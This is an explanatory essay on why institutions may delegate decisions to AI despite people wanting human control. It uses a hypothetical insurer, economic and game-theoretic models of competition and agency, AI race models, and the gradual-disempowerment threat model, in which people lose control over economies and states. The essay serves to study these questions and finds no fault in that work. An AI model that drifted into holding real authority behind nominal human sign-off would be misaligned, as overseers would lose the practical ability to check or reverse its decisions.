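# Individual preferences for human control and institutional pressure to delegate decisions to AI

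## What it means to delegate a decision to AI

Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system make a decision that a person would otherwise make, whether or not a person signs the result. Employers can delegate decisions about job applications, banks about loans, welfare offices about benefits, and armies about targets. The people who work in these institutions or are affected by their decisions often have views about who should decide, and the institution may act against those views. Economists were studying the gap between the right to decide and actual control over a decision long before AI, and political scientists have long asked how closely governments follow public opinion. Both lines of work are relevant to a newer dispute, in which some writers expect cost and competition to move decisions to AI against most people's wishes. Others expect delegation to stay limited, to be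 easy to undo, or to be something people turn out to want.

### One insurer, four arrangements

A hypothetical health insurer receives 1,000 requests a day to pay for a scan or an operation. At first, twenty examiners handle fifty requests each, with just under ten minutes to read a file, compare it with the policy, and approve or refuse the request. Then the insurer buys an AI system that reads every file first and attaches a recommendation with reasons. All twenty examiners stay and have as much time for each file as before. Next, the insurer cuts the team to two, so each examiner has 500 requests a day and less than a minute for each. The examiners still sign every decision because company rules require a person's name on it. Finally, the insurer stops requiring the signature. The system sends out the decision letters, and a person looks at a case only if the patient appeals.

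The insurer keeps the same software and form when it cuts its staff from twenty examiners to two, and under its written procedures a human still makes the final decision. That is true with twenty examiners, but with two, the system decides most requests and an examiner only signs the result.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) propose that a person delegates when she adopts an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought of her own. This is a better test of delegation than whether a person is present in the process. By this test, an examiner delegates if she copies the AI's recommendation, but not if she uses its summary only to find the right page of a file. The essay concerns private individuals who consult chatbots, but the test works just as well for employees.

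*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a neater definition, in which delegating a task properly includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles for both sides. The two overworked examiners show how these can separate, since the system now controls the outcome but whoever signed a bad refusal is still blamed for it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) notes that a final signature identifies who was accountable but not who shaped the decision.

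Delegation also varies in scope. The insurer might let the system act alone, but only to approve requests under $500. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a 2026 framework for supply chains, separates authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out. A system can have full autonomy over a narrow set of decisions. The kind of decision matters too, and Tomašev and colleagues single out whether it can be reversed. The insurer can correct a mistaken approval in next month's accounts, but a mistaken refusal of an urgent operation may be impossible to correct by the time anyone reads the appeal.

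### Formal and real authority

The standard vocabulary for the examiner's position comes from an economic model of bosses and subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a subordinate investigates some options and proposes one. The boss can also investigate, but this takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the option she thinks best, and the proposal hardly matters. If she doesn't, she does best to accept the proposal, because an uninformed choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority, because the boss has chosen to defer, sensibly given what she knows.

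Suppose the AI system is the subordinate and the examiner is the boss. Let *E* be the share of requests on which she learns enough to judge for herself, and *α* the share on which the AI's recommendation matches what she would have decided with full knowledge of the file. If the system always has a recommendation, it decides a share 1 − *E* of all requests, and the examiner overrules it on a share *E*(1 − *α*).

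Suppose *α* is 0.9, so that she would disagree with 100 of the day's 1,000 recommendations if she knew every file. With ten minutes per file, she might reach *E* = 0.9 and overrule 90 of them. With less than a minute, *E* might be 0.1, even though she has the same right to refuse any recommendation. She would then overrule 10, and 90 letters would go out that she would have written differently.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates as a rough measure of who has real authority, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. But examiners with different degrees of control can overrule equally often. An examiner who reads every file thoroughly (*E* = 1) and works with a better system (*α* = 0.99) overrules 10 recommendations in 1,000, as many as the less thorough examiner in the arithmetic above. Both provide nominal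 oversight, meaning approval that an institution requires but that rarely changes the outcome. Much of the evidence for nominal oversight comes from government agencies. Only the thorough examiner, though, has human control in the sense used here, which is a practical ability to make, refuse or reverse a decision, with the time and information to do so. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to find out what the examiners read and for how long.

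According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is meaningful only when they can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the person needs competence and time. The two remaining examiners may well be competent, but they lack time, and the other conditions are of little use without it.

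Why would an examiner let *E* fall? Staff cuts are the obvious reason, but the model contains a subtler one. The boss goes on checking until a little more checking costs her as much as it is worth, and with a system that always has a recommendation that condition is

(1 − *α*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *B* is what a right decision is worth to her and *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more checking. The left side is her stake times the chance that a check will change anything. If the system improves from *α* = 0.9 to *α* = 0.99, that falls to a tenth of what it was, and a conscientious examiner with other things to do will check less. Urgency works in the same direction. Aghion and Tirole find that the less time a decision can wait, the more cursory the boss's investigation, and that a boss who trusts the proposal enough will accept it without looking.

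*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that can give the final say either to an AI or to a human employee, who has to make an effort to understand each case. In the simplest numerical version, an employee without an AI investigates every case. If she works with an AI that finds the firm's best answer 90% of the time, and its choices are worth 90% as much to her as her own, she investigates only 19% of cases when she has the final say and 10% when the AI has it. Formal authority makes her investigate somewhat more, but still far less than she would without the AI.

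This also gives firms a reason to hold back. In the same version, a firm that leaves the final say with its employee gains from the AI only if the AI's chance of finding the best answer is higher than the fraction of the best possible result that her own choices would deliver. Otherwise, the firm loses more from her reduced attention than it gains from the AI, and it would do better without the AI. A profit-seeking insurer might therefore keep its examiners in charge even if it doesn't care what they or the patients want. The result is fragile, however, because the model leaves out the savings from employing fewer people, which are the reason for the insurer's staff cuts, and because the firm hands over the final say in the limit of a perfect AI.

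Even an examiner with plenty of time can lose real authority if the system chooses what she looks at. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off on decisions. Park adds that the insurer's managers can rewrite the prompts and rearrange the workflow, but they cannot undo the training that makes the model favour some recommendations over others. Park calls this stacked delegation: the examiner relies on the system, and the insurer relies on the model's vendor, whose choices it can neither see nor renegotiate.

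Even after the insurer drops the signature, its medical director can reverse a decision on appeal or switch the system off. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in afterwards at a cost. The boss will step in only when the mistake would cost more than the intervention. If a reversal takes $300 of staff time, an insurer that looks only at its own costs will leave in place every error that costs it less than $300, however much it harms the patient. Taking the work back from the system can also become more expensive over time. Twenty experienced examiners could take it back tomorrow, but five years after the last of them has left, the insurer would have to recruit and train a department first.

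### Wants, choices and totals

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that people want humans to decide, that institutions will keep humans deciding, and that humans will go on making most decisions. The first is about preferences, the second about what institutions will do, and the third about the share of decisions humans make.

The insurer may hand the decisions to AI even if nearly all of its members (the people it consists of or answers to, here its employees, shareholders and policyholders) would rather have examiners decide. The managers who choose have a budget to meet, and many patients have their insurance through an employer and cannot easily leave. Conversely, examiners may be glad to give up routine requests for knee scans while the company's lawyers, worried about lawsuits, insist that a person handle each one.

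One institution's choice is also a poor guide to how many decisions AI settles overall. Suppose two insurers each rule on a million requests a year, one through staff and the other through AI, so that AI settles half the total. The insurer that uses AI has lower costs and charges less, and after some years it handles 1.8 million requests while its rival handles 200,000. AI now settles nine requests in ten, though neither insurer has changed its policy, and the patients who switched for the lower premium may still think that a person should decide. A drastic policy change at one firm may also have little effect on the total if the firm is small or if a law prevents other firms from changing their policies.

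A survey can show how much control people want to keep over decisions, and a company's records can show which decisions it delegated to AI. The total amount of delegation depends on people's preferences, companies' choices, and which institutions grow.

### Why someone might want a person to decide

The examiner and the patient may both say that people should make these decisions but mean different things. The examiner wants to keep making the decision herself. The patient does not rule on her own operation under any arrangement, but she wants a person to do it. A person can have one wish without the other. A patient who insists on a human examiner may be happy for software to pick her insurance plan, and an examiner who would fight for her own discretion at work may prefer that no human ever looks at her tax return.

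Their reasons also differ. Either of them may believe that people judge these cases more accurately, a belief they should drop if the AI turns out to make fewer mistakes. Or they may value human decision for its own sake, in which case better software would not remove their objection. The examiner might accept a smaller bonus to keep deciding personally. Economists call what a person gives up to keep control a control premium, and experimenters have tried to measure it.

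Some reasons fit neither description. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that when people hand a decision to a doctor or lawyer, they can contest the advice and the professional is answerable for it, but with a language model they may have no recourse. A patient who wants to be able to contest a decision or sue over it could be satisfied with an AI decision if the insurer offered a real appeal and accepted liability. In the same essay, they acknowledge that AI advice can reach people who cannot find or afford an expert. A patient in pain who gets an answer in a minute instead of two weeks may want delegation for good reasons.

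Whether the insurer takes someone's wish for human control into account depends partly on whose wish it is. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm has reason to leave a decision with an employee when it matters a great deal to her and little to the firm, because she will then accept a lower wage or give way on something else. The insurer can therefore compare what an examiner would give up to keep a decision with what AI would save. The patient makes no such bargain with the insurer, but she can change insurers, complain, or vote for a law.

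All this has become practical because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the testing organisation METR, found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, and in its original measurements the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgement lags behind coding. When AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful.

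Software may thus soon be good enough for an insurer to replace its examiners. If most of the people in the company, or most of those it answers to, want humans to decide, will that keep the insurer from doing so?

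## Models of how competition produces delegation that nobody wants

An insurer whose employees, owners and policyholders all want human examiners to decide can still hand the decisions to AI if it expects to lose customers to a rival that uses AI. Economists and game theorists have several models of how this could happen, based on different assumptions. In some of them, the insurer would delegate even without a rival, so competition may not be the cause.

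### Two insurers

In this illustrative game with invented figures, two insurers of equal size each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether examiners or an AI system will rule on requests. If both keep their examiners, each earns a profit of $10 million a year. If only one delegates, it lowers its premiums, draws customers away from the other and earns $14 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, the savings go into lower premiums, and each earns $10 million again. Human control is also worth *c* million dollars a year to an insurer's members, and the example assumes for now that whoever runs the insurer counts all of that value.

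| | Rival keeps human control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer keeps human control** | 10 + *c* | 5 + *c* |
| **Insurer delegates** | 14 | 10 |

If the rival keeps its examiners, delegating is the better choice when 14 > 10 + *c*, or *c* < 4. If the rival delegates, it is the better choice when 10 > 5 + *c*, or *c* < 5.

If *c* is 3, each insurer does better by delegating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 10 when they could have had 13 by keeping their examiners. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. A promise from the rival to keep its examiners would not help, because an insurer that believed it would still get 14 by delegating and only 13 by not delegating.

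If *c* is 4.5, a believable promise is enough. An insurer that expects its rival to keep human control gets 14.5 by doing the same and 14 by delegating. If it expects the rival to delegate, it gets 10 by delegating and 9.5 by keeping human control. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both insurers keep human control and one where both delegate. They may end up delegating, which is worse for both, only because each expects the other to. If *c* is above 5, each insurer keeps its examiners whatever the other does.

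So far the AI has only moved customers from one insurer to another. Suppose it also does the work better or more cheaply, and adds *q* million to the profit of any insurer that uses it, even when both do. Delegating now earns 14 + *q* against a rival with examiners and 10 + *q* against a rival with AI, so both thresholds rise by *q*. But joint restraint is now better than joint delegation only if *c* is more than *q*, so the dilemma exists only for *c* between *q* and 4 + *q*. If *c* is below *q*, the members prefer delegation, all things considered.

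As the software improves, the insurers can move through all of these situations even if the value people place on human control stays the same. Suppose *c* stays at 6. When *q* is 0, both insurers keep their examiners. When *q* is 1.5, they are in a coordination game, and when it is 3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *q* is 7, the members are better off with AI.

When someone tells a pollster that a person should decide, the answer shows only that *c* is above zero. The dilemma requires *c* to be above *q*, and few polls ask what people would give up to have a person decide. The insurers' behavior doesn't settle the question either, because they delegate both in the dilemma and when *c* is below *q*.

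The game also leaves out a benefit of delegation, which is that policyholders pay less when both insurers pass their savings on. So *c* has to be the value policyholders place on human control after allowing for the cheaper premium. If they prefer the cheaper premium to human control, there is no dilemma to explain.

The model also assumes that the insurers choose only once. If they choose again every year and can see what the other did, restraint may survive. With *c* at 3, an insurer that delegates first gains 1 this year and loses 3 in each later year if its rival delegates in response and never goes back. It will hold back if it gives next year at least a quarter of the weight it gives this year, which is a low threshold for a company. But each insurer has to see what the other is doing, and from outside, two examiners signing 500 decisions a day look much like real human control. Historical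 evidence is needed to tell whether rivals manage such restraint in practice.

The game would not explain delegation well if insurers delegated just as readily where no rival could take their customers. It also implies that firms in the dilemma should welcome a rule that binds every firm, so firms that oppose such a rule are probably not in the dilemma, at least as their managers see it.

### The dilemma in published models

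*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar trap for individuals. People can use AI responsibly, checking its output when the stakes require it, or accept by default whatever it produces. Hila assumes that a person does best by being careless while others are careful and worst by being the only careful one, and that everyone does better if all are careful than if none are. This is again a prisoner's dilemma. For small groups, Hila adds a coordination game over norms. Colleagues gain if they all disclose how they used AI and where their material came from, but one who discloses alone does worse than if she had stayed silent like the others.

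The result can be what Hila calls delegation lock-in. Once most people accept AI output unchecked, those who check it fall behind on volume and stop checking. Results get worse as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge, but the practice can last because conforming has its own rewards. Hila also sketches two outcomes that avoid lock-in. A stubborn minority who like to understand or verify things may preserve a mix of people who check and people who don't, or institutions may impose disclosure rules, audits and penalties that change the incentives.

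None of these payoffs comes from data. The argument depends on carelessness being advantageous in the short run, and it would fail wherever errors are discovered quickly and hurt the person who passed them on. For example, an examiner wouldn't face Hila's dilemma if her supervisor rechecked a tenth of her files the same afternoon.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models in more detail a different reason firms might regret delegating together. Firms that replace workers with AI also reduce demand for their own products, because the workers were customers. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves, but with *N* equal firms it bears only 1/*N* of the lost spending. If each automated task saves *s* and costs the industry ℓ in sales, a firm weighs *s* against ℓ/*N*, whereas all the firms acting together would weigh *s* against ℓ.

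In one illustrative example, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. Each automated task then saves 0.7 of a wage but reduces the industry's sales by 0.35 of a wage. The cost of fitting AI to a task rises as a firm automates more, reaching a full wage for the last task. Firms acting together would automate 35% of tasks, but two rivals would automate 52.5%, ten would automate 66.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%, twice the rate that is best for them. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

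Each firm's choice is best for it whatever its rivals do, so neither foresight nor an unenforceable voluntary agreement helps. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that retraining and employee share ownership reduce excess automation without eliminating it, while a basic income or a tax on capital income does not change the incentive to automate. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result, reduces automation to the level that is best for the firms jointly. Better AI increases the excess because each firm expects to take customers from the others, though in the end none does. Similarly, both insurers in the two-insurer game are drawn by the $14 million, but neither gets it.

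The effect depends on displaced workers staying poorer and being customers of the firms that dismissed them, so the trap would disappear if most of them soon found equally good jobs. A health insurer's former examiners are a tiny fraction of its policyholders, so ℓ is close to zero for a single industry of that kind. The model makes more sense for an economy where many industries lay people off at once. It is a model of lost wages and sales, and would work the same way if nobody cared who made the decisions.

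### Managers who count only part of the members' value

In the two-insurer game, whoever ran the insurer counted all of *c*. In the version without the productivity gain, if members value human control at 6 but the manager gives it half that weight, perhaps because her bonus depends on profit, she acts as if *c* were 3. She then delegates, because 3 is below 4. If she had counted the full 6, she would have kept the examiners whatever the rival did. Even against a rival that delegates, the members would have had 11 instead of 10.

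An organization can delegate against its members' wishes even without a rival. Suppose an insurer with no competitors would earn an extra $4 million a year by delegating decisions to AI. Its members would refuse because they value human control at $6 million a year, but its manager counts only $3 million of that value and so delegates.

Economists call this an agency problem. As Park summarises the theory, delegating decisions saves attention but is risky when the delegate's aims differ from those of the people she acts for and they cannot easily monitor her. The members here already have this problem with the manager before any AI arrives, and AI gives her one more decision on which their interests differ.

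Competition and the manager's discount call for different remedies. If members value control at 3 and the manager counts all of it, replacing her with someone more loyal achieves nothing, because a loyal manager would fear the rival too. The two insurers need an agreement they can enforce, or a law that binds both. If the manager discounts what members want, she may not want an agreement. Suppose AI adds 4 to the profits of any insurer that uses it, and members value control at 6. The members get 16 if both insurers keep their examiners and 14 if both delegate, so they would sign an agreement to keep them. The managers count only half of the 6, so they compare 13 with 14 and refuse. They might also lobby against a law that most of their members would vote for. Managers would count more of *c* if employees or policyholders had seats on the board, if their pay depended on more than profit,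 or if there were liability for wrongful refusals.

In the first example, where AI adds nothing to joint profits, either kind of remedy would work, so it is hard to tell the causes apart by studying a single case. A better test would compare insurers owned by their policyholders with insurers owned by outside investors in the same market. If both kinds delegated equally, the gap between managers and members would explain little. Comparing monopolies with firms that have many rivals would similarly test the effect of competition.

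The manager's weight of one half could also change. In the model's terms, part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that this weight falls as institutions come to depend less on the people who object.

### Growth without a change of mind

Delegation can spread even if no institution ever reconsiders. Suppose that insurers using AI hold 10% of a market, so that their odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, are 1 to 9. Suppose too that lower premiums raise those odds by 20% a year. After *t* years the odds are

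(1/9) × 1.2<sup>*t*</sup>.

That comes to about 0.69 after ten years, a market share of 41%, and 4.26 after twenty years, a share of 81%. Delegating insurers pass half the market in the thirteenth year. The population of insurers changes because some grow and others shrink, which is called selection.

At a growth rate of 5% a year instead of 20%, delegating insurers would have only 23% of the market after twenty years, and a new law or a better product might have changed the market by then. If patients avoided insurers that had no examiners, selection would favour human control and delegating insurers would lose market share.

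Selection also weakens the most reassuring result of the two-insurer game, that both insurers keep their examiners when *c* is above 5. Let *c* be 6 and suppose one insurer delegates anyway, through a mistake or a reckless manager. The other still does better by keeping its examiners, which gives it 5 + 6 = 11, than by delegating, which gives it 10. But only 5 of that 11 is money, while its rival has 14 to spend on advertising and lower premiums. Over the years, the insurer that served its members better may shrink. It can avoid this if its members' preference brings in or saves money, for example if policyholders pay a higher premium for human review or examiners accept lower salaries to keep their discretion.

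The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, that customers can and do switch to get a lower price, and that rivals never copy the successful firms. It fits a competitive insurance market better than a welfare office, whose claimants cannot go elsewhere. To test it, researchers would have to follow similar firms from before some of them delegated decisions to AI and see whether the ones that did grew faster. Data from a single point in time showing that large firms use more AI would prove little, because growing firms may have more money to spend on it.

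### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher form of competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only one can win. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

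The simplest version has *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is a greater risk of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when

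*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or teams take full precautions if that comes to more than 1. Precautions fall as teams or enmity increase. They rise with *μ*, because a large spread in capability means that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If *e* is 0, and no team minds another's success, nobody cuts anything.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous than this. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, which means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

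| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close second has to cut precautions to stay ahead. In their model, extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger field is seldom weak.

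The model can be applied to delegation by treating "precautions" as human review that takes time. Two armies that each want to strike first may be in a similar race, but the two insurers aren't, since the slower one keeps some customers. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of evolutionary models, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise work on AI races for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests. They point out that open and commercial AI models already coexist, with different prices and uses, and that most race models ignore users, whose distrust could make recklessness a disadvantage.

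The model would also be wrong about any field in which careful teams were as fast as careless ones, for example because human reviewers caught mistakes that would have caused weeks of delay later. The warning about information applies only to information about how capable rivals are. The parties to an agreement would still need to know whether their rivals are taking precautions.

### Delegating in order to influence a rival

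In the models so far, institutions delegate to save money or time. In an older theory, they delegate because of how others will respond. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is about bargaining between adversaries who watch and interpret each other's behaviour. Schelling's later book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) discussed handing a negotiation to a delegate as a way to commit to a position. If the other side knows that the delegate won't give way, it may as well concede.

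The economist John Vickers brought the idea into the theory of firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how competing owners would pay their managers. In a textbook example, two firms sell the same product, the first unit would sell for $12 more than it costs to make, and the price falls by $1 with every unit they put on sale. If the owners themselves choose how much to make, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one owner hires a manager, pays her partly for sales, and lets the rival know, the manager makes 6 units. The rival, expecting this higher output, cuts back to 3, and the first firm earns $18 while the rival earns $9. If the rival hires such a manager too, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns $11.52, and both owners wish that neither had delegated.

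The owners face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two insurers, even though their managers are no cheaper or cleverer than the owners themselves. Customers benefit because they can buy 9.6 units instead of 8, at a lower price, so calling this delegation that "nobody wants" means only that no owner wants it.

If firms compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward managers less than profit alone would justify. The managers then set higher prices, which lets the rival do the same, and the owners gain at the customers' expense. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, find that if owners can shape their managers' incentives freely enough, the outcome is the same whether firms set prices or quantities. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) derived predictions from the theory about how owners would reward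 or penalise managers for sales, tested them on actual pay, and failed to confirm them. The effects of sales and profits on pay varied a great deal between firms and industries.

The theory implies that an insurer can strengthen its bargaining position, and so profit, by giving up the power to override an AI system, even though its members value that power. Suppose the system settles the insurer's payment disputes with hospitals, and the insurer can show that no manager will ever step in. Hospitals may then accept offers that they would have fought if they could appeal to a person.

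The hospitals have to believe it, however. If a manager can easily rewrite the system's instructions, the hospitals will ask to deal with the manager instead. Limits that the vendor trained into the model would be more convincing because the insurer cannot remove them, though Park regards such limits as a loss of control for the insurer. An insurer that delegates for this reason should want hospitals to know. If insurers keep quiet about their AI, or keep offering hospitals a person to talk to, they are delegating for some other reason.

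### Evolutionary models of AI delegates

In some recent models, people choose AI delegates, play a game through them, and then imitate or are replaced by whoever did best. Han and colleagues describe one based on experiments with the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must contribute enough to a common fund or risk losing its money. People could play for themselves, program an agent, or pick a ready-made one. In the model, picking a ready-made agent did best in the long run, probably because an agent follows a fixed plan, while people react to what others did in the last round.

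In the experiments behind the model, delegation also made groups more likely to succeed, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. Han and colleagues suggest that the unequal winnings may explain this. Delegation could therefore spread in such a population because it works, even though most people say they don't want it and no rival forces them into it. The finding depends on a task that rewards consistency. In a game that rewarded quick adjustment to surprises, a fixed agent might well do worse than a person.

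Other simulations start from a population that has already delegated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) modelled 512 users who choose and instruct AI assistants by imitating users with better results, to find out which combinations of model and attitude (collective or selfish) selection favours. The users barely supervise their assistants, because the assistants interact so quickly that checking each decision would be impractical or expensive. Such a simulation can show what kind of AI spreads, but not that competition drives out human control, because the users have hardly any control at the start.

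*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) comes closest to modeling whether restraint can survive. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems with fewer moral constraints have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when that benefits them and act otherwise when it doesn't. Ao and Wu reply that a constraint also changes how others behave. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation but defect if they expect the other side to. People can't see each other's type, but they can see which AI the other person uses. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI lets its user choose whether to cooperate or defect.

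In the model's illustrative example, players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. With moral AI, the required share falls to one sixth, because a cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that cooperating is safe.

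Now suppose that 30% are conditional cooperators. The paper's formulas imply that just over half of them use the moral AI, and that cooperators earn 1.10 on average in material terms, compared with 1 when everyone defects. Selfish people earn 1.64, because they exploit the moral AI's users. If the types that earn more become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one sixth, at which point nobody uses the moral AI. It falls out of use even though it raised average earnings for both groups, because it raised selfish people's earnings more.

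Ao and Wu then vary the assumptions. If people have only a 50% chance of seeing which AI the other side uses, demand for the moral AI runs out when cooperators fall to a third of the population, instead of 16.7%. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, demand lasts until cooperators fall to a lower share. With a one-in-ten chance of this, that share is about 15.5%.

Letting people refuse to deal with each other changes the result more. In one stable outcome, everyone, including selfish people, then uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who does not. Both types earn the same, so selection against the cooperators stops. In other stable outcomes, the selfish still do better. But the collapse in the basic model depends on people having to play with whomever they meet, so the model would poorly predict a market in which users of constrained AI could choose their partners. A hospital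 may be able to turn away an insurer that has no human reviewers, though a patient usually can't if their employer chose the insurer.

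## The argument that institutions stop needing the people who object

The manager who gave her members' wish for human control only half its weight still had reasons to give it some. Unhappy examiners can resign or work slowly, and unhappy policyholders can leave. Once AI does the examiners' work, she no longer has to worry about them resigning. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from one firm to the economy, culture and the state. The paper first circulated in January 2025 and appeared that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In what it calls gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over all three step by step as AI replaces their participation. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and there may be no single decision that a majority would recognise as the time to object.

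### Influence that comes from being useful

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments already deliver much of what people want, though they don't call these systems just, and that AI could make them deliver less. People keep the systems in line partly through explicit acts such as voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The rest of their influence comes from the systems' dependence on them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated even when there is no election. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that civilisation serves people, to the extent that it does, mainly because they are so useful to it.

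The next premise is that AI could end people's usefulness to institutions almost everywhere. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. An AI that matched people at most mental work could take the new jobs as well. Employers could prefer it even if it had no hostile goals and its abilities had improved gradually.

Explicit acts would then weaken too, because many of them rely on the institution needing the people who object. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to spend, which most people get from wages. Voters can replace a minister, but the minister relies on officials to carry out policy. If AI systems draft the rules and handle the cases, she may be in the same position as an examiner with 500 files a day.

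Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they would count as an existential catastrophe. This is the hardest step to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's agency, and the loss of any realistic way to restore it as separate stages that each need their own argument. People can delegate a great deal and still be able to take decisions back or switch to other systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without giving a probability or date for it.

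### Four reasons for a firm to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms. The first is competitive pressure, as in the two-insurer game. The second is scalability, which applies even to a firm without rivals. An insurer that wants twice as many examiners has to recruit and train them, but it can run a second copy of a program the same afternoon for the price of the computing.

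The third incentive is governance gaps. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages and follow rules on hours and safety, while few equivalent rules apply to software. Laws that protect workers therefore make replacing them with software more attractive. The fourth is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and institutions stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to overtake them. Students may decide not to become examiners, and the insurer may close its training scheme. Ten years later, the insurer would have to use AI because it couldn't find examiners, even if the software never became as good as expected.

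The remedies therefore differ. Equal taxes on wages and software would narrow the governance gap but would not make people easier to copy. An agreement between rivals would relieve competitive pressure, but a generation of would-be examiners would still have trained for other work.

### The same majority with less leverage

Suppose an insurer without rivals could earn an extra $4 million a year by delegating decisions to AI, but 90% of its members want people to decide. The manager gives their wish some weight for its own sake, treating ignoring it as a $1.5 million cost. She also expects that delegating would cause a strike and resignations costing $3 million. The total of $4.5 million exceeds the gain, so she keeps the examiners in charge.

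Over the next few years she lets AI sort the files and draft the letters, while examiners still make the decisions. A strike would now cost only $1 million and the total has fallen to $2.5 million, so she hands the decisions over to AI. A pollster asking every year would have found the same 90%.

The poll records what people want but not what it would cost to ignore them. The members may also be slow to notice that their leverage is shrinking. The manager leaves the examiners in charge as long as a protest would cost more than $2.5 million, so the members can go years without seeing any effect.

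A law could make up for the lost leverage. A $2 million penalty for delegating would bring the total back to $4.5 million. But the members would then depend on legislators, who would need their own reasons to listen to them.

### A state that can do without its taxpayers

Modern states need their citizens to pay taxes and to work as officials, soldiers and police. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a state that collects its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for administration and security depends less on its citizens. Elections may continue, but officials risk less by disappointing voters and more by disappointing the companies.

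In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state that relies on AI to one that relies on oil. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people either because they profit from it or because those people could threaten their power. A government that relies on oil gets little return from educating its citizens. A government or company that relies on AI would have even less reason to invest in people, because AI could also replace the workers and administrators whom an oil state still needs. Unlike oil, AI doesn't run out, so there would be no need to prepare for a time without it.

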